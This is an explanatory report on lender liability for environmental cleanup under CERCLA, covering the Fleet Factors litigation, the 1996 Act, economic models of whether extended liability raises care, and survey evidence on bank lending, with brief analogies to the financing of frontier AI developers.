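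The trial court refused to dismiss the case against Fleet, and Fleet appealed. The government argued that a lender should lose the exemption if it took any part in management at all. Fleet wanted the *Mirabile* test, under which a lender loses the exemption only by taking part in day-to-day operations. Kravitch (1990), in *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp*, rejected both. Under the government's test, lenders would have lost the exemption for doing their ordinary work, since they often get involved in a borrower's finances to protect their loans. Fleet's test would have made the exemption pointless, because anyone who runs a facility's operations is already liable as an operator.

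Kravitch settled on a test in between. A lender would be liable if it took part in the borrower's financial management to a degree that showed "a capacity to influence the corporation's treatment of hazardous wastes". It did not need to have made any decisions about waste, as long as it was so broadly involved in management that it "could affect hazardous waste disposal decisions if it so chose". Lenders could still monitor any part of a borrower's business and make occasional financial decisions to protect their security.

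The government alleged that Fleet did far more than that after the plant closed, approving shipments, setting prices, deciding when to lay off workers, controlling access to the site and stopping the printer from selling barrels of chemicals. Kravitch thought the alleged conduct of Fleet's agents would make it liable as an operator anyway. The court could therefore have sent the case to trial without deciding how little involvement would make a lender liable. The U.S. Department of Justice made a similar point when it urged the Supreme Court not to hear Fleet's appeal, and the Court declined to in 1991.

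Less than three months after Kravitch's ruling, another appeals court described the exemption in terms lenders found much more comfortable. *In re Bergsoe Metal Corporation* (Kozinski, 1990) concerned a lead-recycling plant in St. Helens, Oregon. The town's port authority had issued bonds to pay for the plant, held the deed, and leased the plant back to the company. The rent equalled the payments due on the bonds and went straight to a bank. Once the bonds were paid off, the company could buy the plant for $100. The plant failed and left the site contaminated, and the company's shareholders tried to make the port authority pay for the cleanup.

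Kozinski decided that the port authority owned the plant only on paper. It held the deed as part of a financing arrangement, and the company paid the taxes and insurance and bore the risk of damage. The shareholders pointed out that the port authority had encouraged the project and had the right to inspect the plant and to take it over after a default. Kozinski replied that nearly every secured lender gives such encouragement and has such rights. The important thing was "not what rights the Port had, but what it did", and it had not managed the plant.

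Whether the two courts disagreed is debatable. Kozinski wrote in a footnote that both required a lender to exercise actual management authority, and the U.S. Department of Justice agreed. On that reading, Kravitch's test applies only to a lender that already takes part in financial management, and the lender's capacity to influence waste disposal then shows whether it is too involved. But a lender reading Kravitch's words could reasonably fear liability for a power it had never used. Erdevig concluded that the two decisions had left lenders less certain about their liability.

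### Would lenders investigate or stand back?

Kravitch expected the ruling to make borrowers handle their waste better. Lenders would look into a company's waste treatment before lending and charge more if it was poor, giving the company a strong reason to improve. After lending, they would keep checking and would refuse further money to borrowers that fell short of acceptable standards. A lender already so involved that it was likely to lose the exemption anyway would have good reason to deal with the waste rather than avoid finding out about it.

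The argument about checks before the loan is fairly convincing, since a lender risks nothing by looking at a site it has not yet financed. The problem arises after the loan is made. Suppose a bank's inspector finds leaking drums at a factory that is behind on its payments. The bank can require the factory to replace them, but if the factory obeys, the bank has shown that it can influence how the factory treats its waste. Kravitch's assurance covered monitoring and occasional financial decisions, but it was unclear whether it also covered ordering a factory to replace its drums. The bank might find it safer to say nothing, or to call in the loan and leave the drums in place.

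A federal trial court had made this argument a year earlier in *Guidice v. BFG Electroplating*, which Erdevig summarizes. It warned that if lenders could lose the exemption too easily, they would drop troubled borrowers and hurry to collect what they were owed. A generous exemption, on the other hand, would let a bank watch over the borrower's waste without risk. The bank would have a reason to do so, because a large cleanup bill could leave the borrower unable to repay. (The same court nevertheless held the bank liable for the eight months after foreclosure when it owned the property.)

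Midwestern bankers likewise told Erdevig's colleagues that they were generally unwilling to lend to businesses that handled hazardous materials, and that some had refused to foreclose on polluted land. One bank with a bad mortgage on a scrap yard collected what it could from other collateral, then took a loss rather than become the yard's owner. When a bank walks away like this, nobody is left in charge of the polluted site, which is worse for the neighbors than if the bank had foreclosed and cleaned it up.

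Other stories that bankers told were less relevant. The Christian Science Monitor's *Courts* (1990) relays one from William Bitner, president of the New York State Bankers Association, about Manufacturers Hanover Trust. The bank was managing a commercial property on Long Island as executor of an estate, not lending against it. The property was valued at $2.5 million and needed a cleanup costing more than $1 million. The estate could cover the bill, but Bitner feared that a bank in this position might have to pay if the estate could not.

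The government thought the banks were exaggerating. Fleet and its supporters told the Supreme Court that Kravitch's ruling had "sent a shock wave throughout the country". The U.S. Department of Justice replied that Fleet's side had offered no evidence of harm and that the department had rarely sued lenders. Multinational Monitor (1991), a magazine critical of large corporations, cited 1990 figures from the EPA, which had identified only 34 Superfund cases that involved lenders. Just six of the country's more than 30,000 lenders had contributed to a cleanup. The magazine also found no environmental liabilities reported in the annual reports of six large bank holding companies in the states with the most Superfund sites.

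These figures show that few lenders had paid by 1990, but they do not refute the banks' claims. Nearly all of the cases must have begun before Kravitch's ruling in May of that year, so the figures reveal little about its effect. A bank that refused a loan or abandoned a scrap yard to avoid liability would not appear in a count of lenders that paid. The bankers, for their part, wanted Congress to protect them, so they had a strong reason to describe the damage as severe. Neither side had measured what happened to lending or pollution, and researchers did so only later.

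### The EPA's rule and the 1996 Act

In June 1991 the EPA proposed a rule to reassure lenders, which took effect in April 1992. The rule restricted liability to lenders that actually took part in management, and expressly excluded lenders with a "mere capacity to influence" operations. While the borrower still held the property, a lender would lose the exemption only if it took control of how the borrower handled hazardous substances or acted as the manager of the whole business.

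Bowen (1993) explains the reasoning behind the rule in an April order in *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp*. A lender can put heavy pressure on a borrower from outside, as customers, insurers, unions and governments do, without being liable for the result. It becomes liable when it makes the decisions itself from within the borrower's hierarchy. So a bank can threaten to cut off a factory's credit unless the factory replaces its leaking drums, but it risks liability if it starts to direct the factory's waste disposal.

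Bowen, the trial judge, suspended Fleet's case until the rule was ready, then applied it. After the trial, Bowen (1993) held in *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* that Fleet had kept the exemption until the liquidator arrived. Fleet had paid a skeleton crew and approved every shipment, but it did so to sell the cloth left in the plant, as any sensible lender would have done, and it had no employees on site. Bowen also rejected the claim that Fleet had blocked the sale of chemicals, because the printer's owners had thought they needed Fleet's permission to sell, and their requests had never properly reached it.

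Fleet lost because of what its agents did afterwards. To make room for the auction, Baldwin moved several hundred corroded, leaking drums to remote parts of the plant and burst one of them. Nix's workers then crushed drums with tractors, hacked asbestos insulation off the equipment with hatchets, and stayed for more than eighteen months. Under the EPA's rule, a lender that had foreclosed could prepare property for sale, but it could not handle an obvious environmental hazard of this size without following the official cleanup procedures. Fleet therefore had to pay for spreading waste around the plant, rather than for lending to a polluter.

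The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in *Kelley v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994), after the State of Michigan and the Chemical Manufacturers Association challenged it. A company that pays for a Superfund cleanup can sue others to recover part of the cost, so exempting lenders leaves more of the bill for everyone else. Silberman wrote for the majority that the EPA had no authority to restrict private parties' right to sue, because Congress had left questions of liability to the courts. According to Erdevig, lenders had worried when the EPA first proposed the rule that courts would not let an agency's rule block private lawsuits. The court refused the EPA's request to reconsider that June, in *Kelley v. EPA* (1994).

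*Lender Liability Under CERCLA* reports that the decision alarmed lenders and made them more eager for Congress to act. The EPA and the Justice Department announced in 1995 that they would keep following the rule in their own cases, but others could still sue.

Congress had already considered a compromise in 1991, when Senator Jake Garn proposed to cap what a lender that had not caused the pollution would owe after foreclosing. According to Erdevig, the lender would have paid no more than the benefit it got from the cleanup, up to the property's market value. Such a cap would have answered Northrop's complaint that banks could profit from a cleanup at public expense, and spared banks a bill larger than the property was worth.

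The law that Congress passed in September 1996, the Asset Conservation, Lender Liability, and Deposit Insurance Protection Act, instead wrote most of the EPA's test into CERCLA. It rejects the capacity-to-influence test outright. A lender that holds its interest in a property primarily as security can now do any of the following without becoming liable as an owner or operator:

- inspect the site and monitor the borrower;
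- put environmental conditions in the loan contract and enforce them;
- require the borrower to clean up contamination;
- give financial or other advice to head off a default;
- renegotiate the loan or allow the borrower more time;
- foreclose, keep the business running or wind it up, and resell the property.

While the borrower is still in possession, a lender loses the exemption only by actually managing the facility. It does so if it takes enough decision-making control over environmental compliance to become responsible for how the borrower handles or disposes of hazardous substances. It also does so if it takes on a manager's responsibility for day-to-day environmental compliance or for substantially all of the facility's operations. Control over finances or administration does not count. After foreclosing, the lender must try to sell the property as soon as commercially reasonable.

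The Act would probably not protect a parent company in T&N's position, because it protects lenders other than banks and similar institutions only when they lend to unaffiliated companies. The Supreme Court dealt with parent companies separately in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998).

Fleet might have had to pay even under the new Act, which exempts lenders only from liability as owners and operators. CERCLA also imposes liability on anyone who arranges the disposal of waste. Bowen found that Fleet's agreements with Baldwin and Nix amounted to arranging disposal, and rejected that ground for liability only because Fleet was already liable as an owner.

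The Future of Life Institute's draft for frontier developers likewise applies only to financiers with day-to-day authority over the work on models. Under the 1996 Act, the bank whose inspector finds leaking drums can demand that the factory replace them, or do nothing, without becoming liable. If it does nothing and the drums poison the water supply, the bank may lose its loan but will not have to pay for the cleanup.

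## When lender liability raises care and when it lowers it

Kravitch expected liable lenders to charge careless borrowers more, which would make the borrowers more careful. But *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford 1995), an influential early paper, used a formal model to show that accidents can become more frequent when lenders are liable for a company that cannot pay damages in full. Several economists who later changed Pitchford's assumptions reached the opposite conclusion.

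### Why a liable lender can make an owner careless

In Pitchford's model, a company has a single owner, who also runs it and could not pay for a serious accident. The owner borrows from one of several competing lenders, so the lender charges only enough to break even on average. After borrowing, the owner decides how careful to be. The lender cannot see that decision, so a contract cannot enforce it, and the lender can affect care only through the repayments it asks for. This is an example of moral hazard, where someone takes less care because others bear part of the loss from an accident.

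Suppose a company borrows $100 million for a project that earns $210 million if there is no accident and nothing if there is one. An accident does $300 million of harm to outsiders. Taking care costs the company's owner $7 million and lowers the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. This is well worth the cost, because it saves an average of $30 million in harm and $21 million in revenue.

If the lender is not liable and expects the owner to take care, it gets its money back nine times out of ten. It therefore asks for 111.1, which gives it 100 on average. The owner keeps the other 98.9 if there is no accident. Care raises the chance of keeping that money by ten percentage points, which is worth 9.9 to the owner. Because care costs only 7, the owner takes care.

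Now suppose the law makes the lender pay for all 300 of harm. Even with a careful owner, the lender has to pay one time in ten, which costs it 30 on average. It therefore needs an average of 130 back, and because it can collect only when there is no accident, it asks for 144.4. That leaves the owner 65.6, and care is now worth only 6.6, so the owner stops taking care.

The lender can work this out in advance. It expects to pay victims 60 on average and to be repaid only eight times out of ten, so it asks for a repayment of 200. The project still goes ahead because the owner keeps 10 if all goes well, but accidents happen twice as often.

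The owner already loses everything in an accident, so extending liability to the lender cannot make an accident any worse for the owner. The owner pays for the lender's liability only when there is no accident, which makes avoiding one less valuable and gives the owner less reason to prevent it.

A lender lends K and must pay A if there is an accident, which has probability p. The repayment is then R = (K + pA)/(1 − p). If revenue is V, care that lowers the chance of an accident by q is worth q(V − R) to the owner. A larger A raises R, so it makes care worth less to the owner.

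Under full lender liability, victims are fully compensated instead of losing 30 on average, but the owner's average profit falls from 82 to 8. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the project's value falls from 52 to 8. *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, a review by Boyer and Laffont (1995), describes this as a trade-off between fairness and efficiency.

The result also holds when the financier is an outside shareholder instead of a lender. A shareholder who invested the 100 would want about 53% of the company without liability and 69% with it, leaving the owner with 98.9 and 65.6 respectively, as before. Che and Spier draw the same conclusion about outside shareholders who cannot influence how the company behaves.

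### Partial liability

The owner in the example takes care if the repayment is at most 140, because the owner then keeps at least 70, and a tenth of 70 is 7. A lender that expects care and has to pay 260 after an accident breaks even with a repayment of 140. The owner can therefore still take care when the lender's liability is as high as 260.

| What the lender pays after an accident | Repayment if it expects care | What care is worth to the owner (cost: 7) | Resulting chance of an accident |
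|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111.1 | 9.9 | 10% |
| 150 | 127.8 | 8.2 | 10% |
| 260 | 140.0 | 7.0 | 10% |
| 300 | 144.4 | 6.6 | 20% (the repayment rises to 200) |

This assumes that competing lenders offer the lowest repayment at which they break even. With liability of 260, a lender that expects the owner to be careless needs a repayment of 190 to break even, and an owner who has to repay 190 will be careless. Competition should prevent this, because a rival could ask for a repayment of only 140, win the customer and still break even. But an owner who can't compare lenders might have to borrow from one that expects carelessness. In this example, that can happen whenever liability is above 60.

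In Pitchford's own model, the company still receives its income after an accident, and in that case some lender liability is better than none. If the project earns 210 either way and nobody compensates the victims, the owner always keeps 110 after repaying the lender and has no reason to take care. If the lender is liable for 110, it can ask for 100 when there is no accident and all 210 when there is one, keeping 100 and paying the victims 110. The owner now loses 110 in an accident, so taking care is worth 11 to the owner.

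Once the lender's liability exceeds 110, the owner has nothing more to lose, so the lender has to recover the excess by charging more when there is no accident. If the lender is liable for 300, it charges 121.1 when there is no accident, and care is worth only 8.9 to the owner. The owner would buy a safeguard costing 10 if the lender were liable for 110, but not if it were liable for 300. Pitchford concluded that accidents are least frequent when the lender's liability equals everything the owner could lose, which is the company's profit plus the owner's personal wealth.

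Boyer and Laffont point out that Pitchford takes the owner's wealth as given, although a rule that ties liability to wealth would encourage people with little money to own dangerous businesses. They add that lenders who can require an owner to invest could look for one rich enough to cover the harm, and that finding one would solve the problem.

Feess and Hege (2000), in *Environmental Harm and Financial Responsibility*, object that courts would have to find out how rich each owner was, and that owners would hide their wealth to reduce the bill. Partial liability also lets lenders ignore some of the harm, so some projects go ahead that do more harm than good.

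Lender liability also helps if the owner can strip the company by borrowing against its assets and paying out the cash. Che and Spier find that full lender liability stops this, because a lender that must cover whatever the victims cannot collect from the company gains nothing by being paid before them. The company then takes more care than it would with no rule, though still too little.

In the taxi example, a fully liable lender wants $389 back on a $300 loan, which leaves the owner $111 if there is no accident. Care that costs $18 and lowers the chance of an accident by ten percentage points is then worth only $11 to the owner, so the owner doesn't take it. With an ordinary secured loan of the same size, that care would be worth $20, which is more than it costs. Lender liability therefore does good in this model only if the owner would otherwise have borrowed too much.

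### The same effect from the owner's own money

Pitchford found that a minimum equity requirement, which makes the owner put a certain amount of their own money into the company, can reduce accidents exactly as much as partial liability. The owner's care depends only on how much better off the owner is without an accident than with one, and both rules can produce the same difference.

In the version where the company's income of 210 survives an accident, the owner might also have 40 of savings that limited liability protects. A lender liable for 150 can make the owner pledge those savings as well. After an accident, the lender takes the 210 and the 40, keeps 100 to cover its loan, and pays the victims 150. Alternatively, the law could require the owner to invest the 40 in the company. The loan is then only 60, and victims can collect the other 150 of the company's income directly. Under either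 rule, the owner ends up with 150 if there is no accident and nothing if there is one.

Partial lender liability and an equity requirement can differ in who pays the victims. Pitchford notes that partial liability can bring in a larger contribution from the lender. Under an equity requirement, victims do not have to sue a bank.

Full lender liability can also work if the owner invests some money. In the original example, where an accident wipes out the revenue, an owner who invests 4 needs to borrow only 96. A lender liable for all 300 can then break even with a repayment of 140, so the owner takes care and the victims receive full compensation. Investing 4 reduces the required repayment by as much as lowering the lender's liability by 40 would, because a one in ten chance of paying 40 costs the lender 4 on average.

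### When the lender can see and require care

If the lender can check on the owner, it can make care a condition of the loan. The fully liable lender asks for 144.4 and insists on care, and the owner makes 52 on average instead of 8. Both the owner and the victims are better off than when the lender cannot check.

In this example the owner would have taken care without lender liability, so liability only compensates the victims. Liability makes more difference when care is expensive. If care costs 30 instead of 7, it is still worth having because it saves 51 on average, but 30 of those savings go to outsiders. If the owner and lender owe the victims nothing, they save only 21 between them, which is less than the cost of care, so they don't take it even if the lender can see everything. If the lender is liable for the full harm, they save the whole 51 and choose care.

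Monitoring is therefore not enough. Che and Spier observe that a well-informed lender with no liability will use its information to pursue the interests it shares with the company, including keeping money away from victims. Liability without monitoring would not help here either. Even an owner who kept all 210 of the revenue would gain only 21 from care, so no charge or discount on the loan could make spending 30 on it worthwhile.

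Boyer and Laffont (1994) prove in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* that full liability produces the right amounts of care and lending when the bank can see both the company's profits and its care. They think Kravitch implicitly assumed that the bank can see both.

They also mention that the British government made a version of her argument in the early 1990s, when it refused to protect banks from the cost of cleaning up their customers' sites. It thought banks had more influence over managers than regulators did.

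Monitoring a company costs money. In the example, under full liability, the owner gets 52 with enforced care and 8 without it, so monitoring is worth up to 44. Feess and Hege include the cost of monitoring in their model and treat Pitchford's result as the special case in which monitoring is extremely inefficient. They find that full liability is better than partial liability if the company prefers to pay for monitoring.

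As evidence that monitoring is usually worthwhile, they note that most companies agree to it and that environmental auditors think it works. This evidence is reasonable for chemical plants, which insurers and banks have learned to inspect, but weaker for hazards that nobody yet knows how to audit, which may include those of frontier AI models.

Feess and Hege nevertheless think lender liability is never the best rule. A company can avoid it by selling bonds to thousands of small investors, none of whom is worth suing or has any reason to inspect the plant. Feess and Hege would instead require a company to prove in advance that it, an insurer or a lender could pay for the harm.

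### When the lender sets the terms

Pitchford's result depends on competition among lenders. In *Bargaining power and the impact of lender liability for environmental damages*, Balkenborg (1997) considered what happens when the lender has more power over the terms, including when it can dictate them.

A lender with that power and no liability would demand the full revenue of 210 in the original example as repayment. The owner would then have no reason to take care, and the lender would earn 68 on average. To give the owner a reason, the lender would have to share the profit by lowering the repayment to 140, and it would then earn only 26. The lender therefore accepts twice as many accidents because it earns more that way.

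When a company is more profitable, making the lender liable leaves the owner better off and encourages care. If the project earns 400, the lender makes 220 by taking everything and 197 by leaving the owner 70, which is enough to encourage care. If the lender is liable for the full 300 of harm, it makes 160 by taking everything and 167 by leaving the owner 70. It therefore leaves the owner 70, and the chance of an accident falls from 20% to 10%.

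Balkenborg concluded that society should prefer joint liability to liability for the company alone when the lender is powerful. The best amount of liability is often higher than the harm. If the project earns 300, for instance, the lender chooses care only when its liability exceeds 330. Below that, giving up part of the profit costs the lender more than paying for the extra accidents.

### Contracts that punish small accidents

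In Pitchford's model an accident either happens or does not, so the lender has little information on which to base the contract. Lewis and Sappington (2001), in a comment on *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, allowed for accidents of different sizes and a wider range of loan contracts. Che and Spier explain that a wealthy lender can then be liable for more than Pitchford's limit, possibly for the full harm, without making the owner careless. The lender charges less if there is no accident and much more if there is one.

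Adding a small accident to the original example shows how this can work. The small accident does 30 of harm and leaves the revenue intact. A careful owner has a 10% chance of a small accident and a 10% chance of the large one, while a careless owner has a 20% chance of each. If the lender is liable for all the harm and charges the same repayment whenever the company has money, it must charge 147.8. Care is then worth 6.2 to the owner, which is less than it costs.

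The lender can do better by taking all 210 after even a small accident, because it then needs only 140 if there is no accident. The owner keeps the other 70 if there is no accident, and care raises the chance of that from 60% to 80%. Care is therefore worth 14 to the owner, twice what it costs. Lewis and Sappington derive a contract of this kind in the technical appendix to *Employing Lenders' Deep Pockets to Resolve Judgement-Proof Problems*. Under their contract, the producer gives up all its assets once the damage passes a threshold.

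Under such terms, an owner who would lose everything over a small accident has a strong reason to hide it. The lender receives 180 after a small accident, once it has paid the victims, but only 140 if there is no accident. Che and Spier exclude such contracts from their model, partly because a lender that gains when a company does badly might sabotage it. They also note that these contracts are uncommon in practice.

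In a reply also titled *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, Pitchford (2001) accepted that liability has a smaller perverse effect when lenders are wealthy and have bargaining power. The original result therefore holds for competing lenders with simple contracts, but not for lenders in general.

These arguments also assume that the lender can pay. The economist Tirole studied guarantors who may be judgment-proof, and warned of snowball effects, in which extending liability harms people other than the original victims. For example, if a bank failed because it was liable for a borrower's accident, its depositors and other borrowers could be harmed.

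### Hidden profits, hidden care and hidden risks

In Pitchford's model, the lender does not know how careful the owner is. Boyer and Laffont instead consider a bank that can see the company's safety work but not its profits. The owner can hide profits by running up unnecessary expenses or moving money to associated companies. Under full liability, the bank bears the whole harm but the owner keeps part of the benefit, so the bank turns down projects that would be good for society.

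Suppose a project earns 400 and the owner can hide all but 140 of it. A bank that is liable for 300 of harm needs a repayment of 144.4 to break even, so it will not lend, although with care the project would be worth 223 to society. If the bank's liability were 260, it would break even at 140 and might make the loan. This argument for partial liability differs from Pitchford's because the owner takes care either way, and the benefit is that a worthwhile project can get funded.

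Boyer and Laffont also study a bank that makes the offer itself and can see the owner's profits but not the owner's care. Under full liability, this bank still encourages care too rarely and also refuses too many loans. For example, on the original project, which earns 210, a dominant lender that is liable for all 300 earns 8 if it lets the owner be careless and loses 4 if it pays for care, so it accepts carelessness.

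More liability does not help, because the lender would prefer care only if its liability exceeded 420, and it stops lending above 340. Boyer and Laffont conclude that in such cases the government needs to subsidize the project as well as make the bank liable. In this example, liability just above 420 and a subsidy of a little more than 16 would get a careful project financed. But a government would hesitate to subsidize a dangerous business, and it would need to know a lot about the business to set the right amounts.

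When the lender does not know how dangerous the project is, however, Balkenborg (2004) finds in *On extended liability in a model of adverse selection* that the best rule is full liability, or even punitive liability, which exceeds the harm. Limited knowledge is therefore not always a reason to reduce a lender's liability.

### A bank that rescues the company

Most of these models end with the accident, when the owner of a ruined company loses everything. In practice, a bank can lend to the company again. In *Environmental Risks*, Gobert and Poitevin studied banks that cannot commit beforehand to lending again. They found that liable banks are more willing to refinance a company after an accident, which weakens the company's incentive to prevent one.

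One reason a liable bank might be more willing to fund a company after an accident is that the company's income reduces what the bank must pay victims. For example, a company might owe victims 300, and reopening its plant would cost 100 and bring in 180. If the victims had first claim on the income, they would take all 180, so a bank without liability would refuse to fund the reopening. A liable bank must pay the victims 300 if the plant stays shut. If it reopens the plant, it spends 100 and owes the victims only the remaining 120, which saves it 80. The owner keeps a company that would otherwise have closed, and has less to fear from an accident.

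According to Gobert and Poitevin, a company with a liable bank still spends as much on prevention as it would if the bank could commit itself in advance. That spending is enough if the company and the bank together bear the full harm. If they bear only part of it, the company spends too little, and society may do better by not holding the bank liable, so that the threat of closure still gives the company a reason to prevent harm.

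### Care that is partly visible

A lender can usually see some precautions and not others. It can check that a factory has installed a double-walled tank, but not whether the night shift watches the gauges. *Extended liability for environmental accidents* (Hutchinson and van ’t Veld, 2005) models both types of care. In the model, extending liability made the company and its financiers bear the whole cost of accidents, yet the company still did not take the ideal amount of care.

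The rule also reduced the number of companies in the dangerous industry, which was too high without it. More companies left than would have been ideal if companies had taken perfect care, but their leaving was the best available outcome given the care companies actually took.

They found that a regulator could do strictly better by requiring the visible precautions and not holding the financiers liable. Combining that regulation with extended liability distorted the company's incentives further. Pitchford's mechanism may explain why. A law that requires the tank does not make the lender charge for future damages, so the owner keeps more of the profit and has more reason to watch the gauges.

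A serious objection to using lenders as inspectors is that if a lender can see only what a regulator can see, the regulator may as well require precautions directly. Extended liability has an advantage over regulation mainly when financiers know more than regulators or have more influence, as the British government believed banks did.

### Regulators and several financiers

Regulation and extended liability can also complement each other. *The Benefits of Extended Liability* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2006) examines whether care improves when the financier's money can be used to pay a company's fines. In its model, a regulator can fine the company after an accident and reward it for a clean record, but cannot control its contracts with financiers.

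Let e be the chance that no accident happens, ψ(e) the company's cost of achieving it, and G the difference between the regulator's reward and its fine. A company left to itself raises e until the cost of a little more safety equals G, so that G = ψ′(e). When a financier dictates terms, it can get care only by leaving the company some profit, because the company has no wealth of its own. The financier would rather keep that profit, so it pays the company less after a good outcome than after a bad one. This offsets part of the regulator's incentive and lowers care to the level where G = ψ′(e) + eψ″(e).

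If the cost of care is ψ(e) = e²/2, the financier's interference cuts care from G to G/2. With several such financiers, each ignores how its terms affect the others. Hiriart and Martimort show that with n financiers G = ψ′(e) + n·eψ″(e), so in this example care falls to G/3 with two financiers and G/4 with three.

The regulator can compensate by making G larger, but a bigger fine has no effect unless somebody can pay it, so the financier's wealth becomes useful. Over a middle range of wealth, care rises with the amount the regulator can seize. Beyond that range, the regulator can already do as well as if it controlled the contracts, so more wealth does not raise care further. The total wealth needed to reach that point grows in proportion to the number of financiers, even if together they provide no more capital than one would.

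If the company has more bargaining power instead, its profits are large enough to pay the fine the regulator needs, and extending liability adds nothing. If the regulator can impose fines but not pay rewards, Hiriart and Martimort reach the same result as Pitchford, that a fine so large the financier has to help pay it can reduce care. They conclude that the best targets for extended liability are financiers with a unique relationship to the company, because the company cannot easily replace them and they can therefore set the terms.

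None of these models includes a race between companies. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) comes closer, with competing teams that each have a manager and a contestant who may cheat. It analyses what happens when the manager has to pay part of the contestant's fine.

Whether sharing a fine with a team's manager reduces cheating depends on the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the expected fine is low, sharing it never reduces cheating and sometimes increases it. If it is high, sharing it never increases cheating and can reduce it if the manager's share is set correctly. Outside financiers differ from team managers, but the result suggests that extending liability to financiers could reduce care in a race between developers if courts rarely awarded damages.

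The table sets out the conditions that decide whether extended liability raises care. "Hidden" care is care that the financier cannot check.

| Condition | Effect of extended liability on care | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The financier can check care cheaply and require it | Raises care that would otherwise cost the company and financier more than it saved them; full liability works best | Boyer and Laffont; Feess and Hege |
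| Care is hidden, lenders compete, and the owner already stands to lose everything | Lowers care if liability is high enough | Pitchford |
| Care is hidden, and the owner still has something to lose | Raises care until liability reaches the owner's total means, then lowers it | Boyer and Laffont |
| The owner would otherwise borrow against all the company's assets and take out the cash | Raises care, though not to the ideal level | Che and Spier |
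| The financier dictates terms and the project is very profitable | Raises care; the best liability may exceed the harm | Balkenborg |
| The financier dictates terms, care is hidden and the project is barely profitable | May end the project before it produces care | Boyer and Laffont |
| The financier is wealthy and can penalize the company for small accidents | Can raise care even at full liability | Lewis and Sappington |
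| The financier is likely to rescue the company after an accident | Lowers care | Gobert and Poitevin |
| Some care is visible and some is hidden | Does not produce ideal care; requiring the visible part by law works better | Hutchinson and van ’t Veld |
| A regulator already uses fines and rewards, and a wealthy financier dictates terms | Raises care up to a point; several financiers need more wealth between them | Hiriart and Martimort |
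| A regulator already uses fines and rewards, and the company has the upper hand | Adds nothing | Hiriart and Martimort |

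## What lenders and parent companies did when their liability changed

A lender that fears liability can refuse risky borrowers, charge them more, or make precautions a condition of the loan. Companies can also restructure their finances so that nobody with money is liable. Only some of these responses make a factory safer. An owner who is refused a loan may borrow from another lender, and one who is charged more may pay without making the factory any safer. Researchers have fairly direct evidence on refusals and higher charges. They have mostly inferred the effect of loan conditions from changes in pollution, and they know least about restructuring.

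### Refusing loans

The American Bankers Association surveyed lenders in 1991, while banks were lobbying Congress for protection from Superfund. According to preliminary results in Healy's *Broader Shield Is Sought Against Cleanup Liability*, 63% of the 7,041 lenders that replied had rejected loan applications for fear of hazardous-waste liability, and more than 275 institutions had abandoned collateral rather than foreclose.

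The 63% is a share of lenders rather than loans, so a bank that had turned away one gas station counts the same as a bank that had stopped lending to gas stations. The association also estimated that 75% of banks had changed how they lent to such businesses, according to Burcat, Shorey and colleagues (1991), in *The Law of Environmental Lender Liability*. But a change could be anything from refusing every applicant to adding a page to the application form.

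Opponents of the banks noted that the banks described few cases. Donahue (1991), in *Dodging Toxic Liability*, points out that William Bitner of the New York State Bankers Association told Congress that banks across the country were avoiding such loans, but gave only one example of a refusal. Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and another campaign group instead accepted the banks' claim and wrote to Congress that if lenders were refusing businesses likely to contaminate land, the law was working.

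Borrowers reported less trouble than the banks' figures suggest. *The Impact of Environmental Liability on Access to Capital for Small Business* (1996), from the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, summarizes a survey of 1,322 small firms that the agency commissioned. Just over one in ten firms that had applied for a loan said environmental liability had been an obstacle. About a fifth of those said lenders had rejected them on environmental grounds, and nearly 65% of the rejected firms got no loan from any lender they approached. These figures imply that environmental risk kept a little over 1% of applicants from borrowing at all.

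Riskier firms were more likely to be refused at least once, but across the whole sample, risk had no significant effect on whether a firm raised the full amount or completed its project. Manufacturers did worse on both counts. The survey also covered firms that had not sought a loan, which a count of rejected applications would miss. Among these, the riskier firms were more likely to say that environmental liability had influenced their decision.

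The answers also varied by region, in a pattern that does not help the banks' case. At least 15% of firms reported an obstacle in four of the Small Business Administration's ten regions, and no more than 4% did in the other six. Georgia, Florida and Alabama, where the *Fleet Factors* ruling bound the courts, are in one of those six. The comparison is rough, because that region includes five other states and lenders elsewhere feared that their own courts would follow the ruling. But it does not suggest that the ruling itself caused most of the refusals.

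Refusing to lend to polluting firms can also prevent them from cleaning up. Firms that wanted to borrow to comply with environmental rules, for example by buying pollution-control equipment, found it harder than other firms to overcome lenders' worries about risk.

The banks' fears had some basis. The EPA could name only six lenders that had contributed to Superfund cleanups, but banks could also face costs without a Superfund case. American Banker's *Farm Lenders Fear Road Ahead May Be Bumpy, Study Finds* describes a survey from about 1994 in which 17% of farm bankers said they had paid to clean up contaminated collateral or other property. Still, the Federal Reserve's *Environmental Liability*, a discussion paper for bankers and bank examiners, explains that banks more commonly gave up their rights to contaminated land than became liable for cleaning it.

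### Inspecting the land before lending

Many banks kept lending but began to inspect the land first. Burcat and colleagues write that by 1991, businesses in many industries could hardly get a loan without paying for an environmental audit and accepting conditions that protected the lender.

In the first phase of an audit, a consultant inspects the site's buildings and drainage and traces who has owned the site and what they did there. If the consultant suspects contamination, a second phase usually involves testing the soil and groundwater. RMA's *New CDR Data Could Help Banks Better Assess Enviro Risk* (2024) cites a 2023 survey by the Environmental Bankers Association that put the average cost of the second phase at $12,785, which banks often pass on to the borrower. The EPA spent more than forty times as much to clean up the Maryland farm in the 1980s, even before adjusting for inflation.

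Companies with a commercial interest produced much of the evidence on how quickly inspections spread. Environmental Data Resources, which sells information about sites, ran a survey with the business-information company Dun & Bradstreet. American Banker's *Environmental risk awareness rises poll shows* reports that 67.2% of the institutions surveyed used a standard environmental screen, up from 38%. The share of real estate lending divisions with an environmental risk manager rose from 8% to 26% in a year.

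An environmental insurer surveyed 30 large commercial mortgage firms and found that 40% had backed out of deals at the last moment for fear of cleanup costs, according to American Banker's *Environmental Risk Real to Mortgage Banks*. It also found that 70% had discovered unsuspected environmental problems on properties for which they had arranged loans, which is a good reason to inspect properties. But the sample was small, and the insurer stood to gain from the firms' anxiety.

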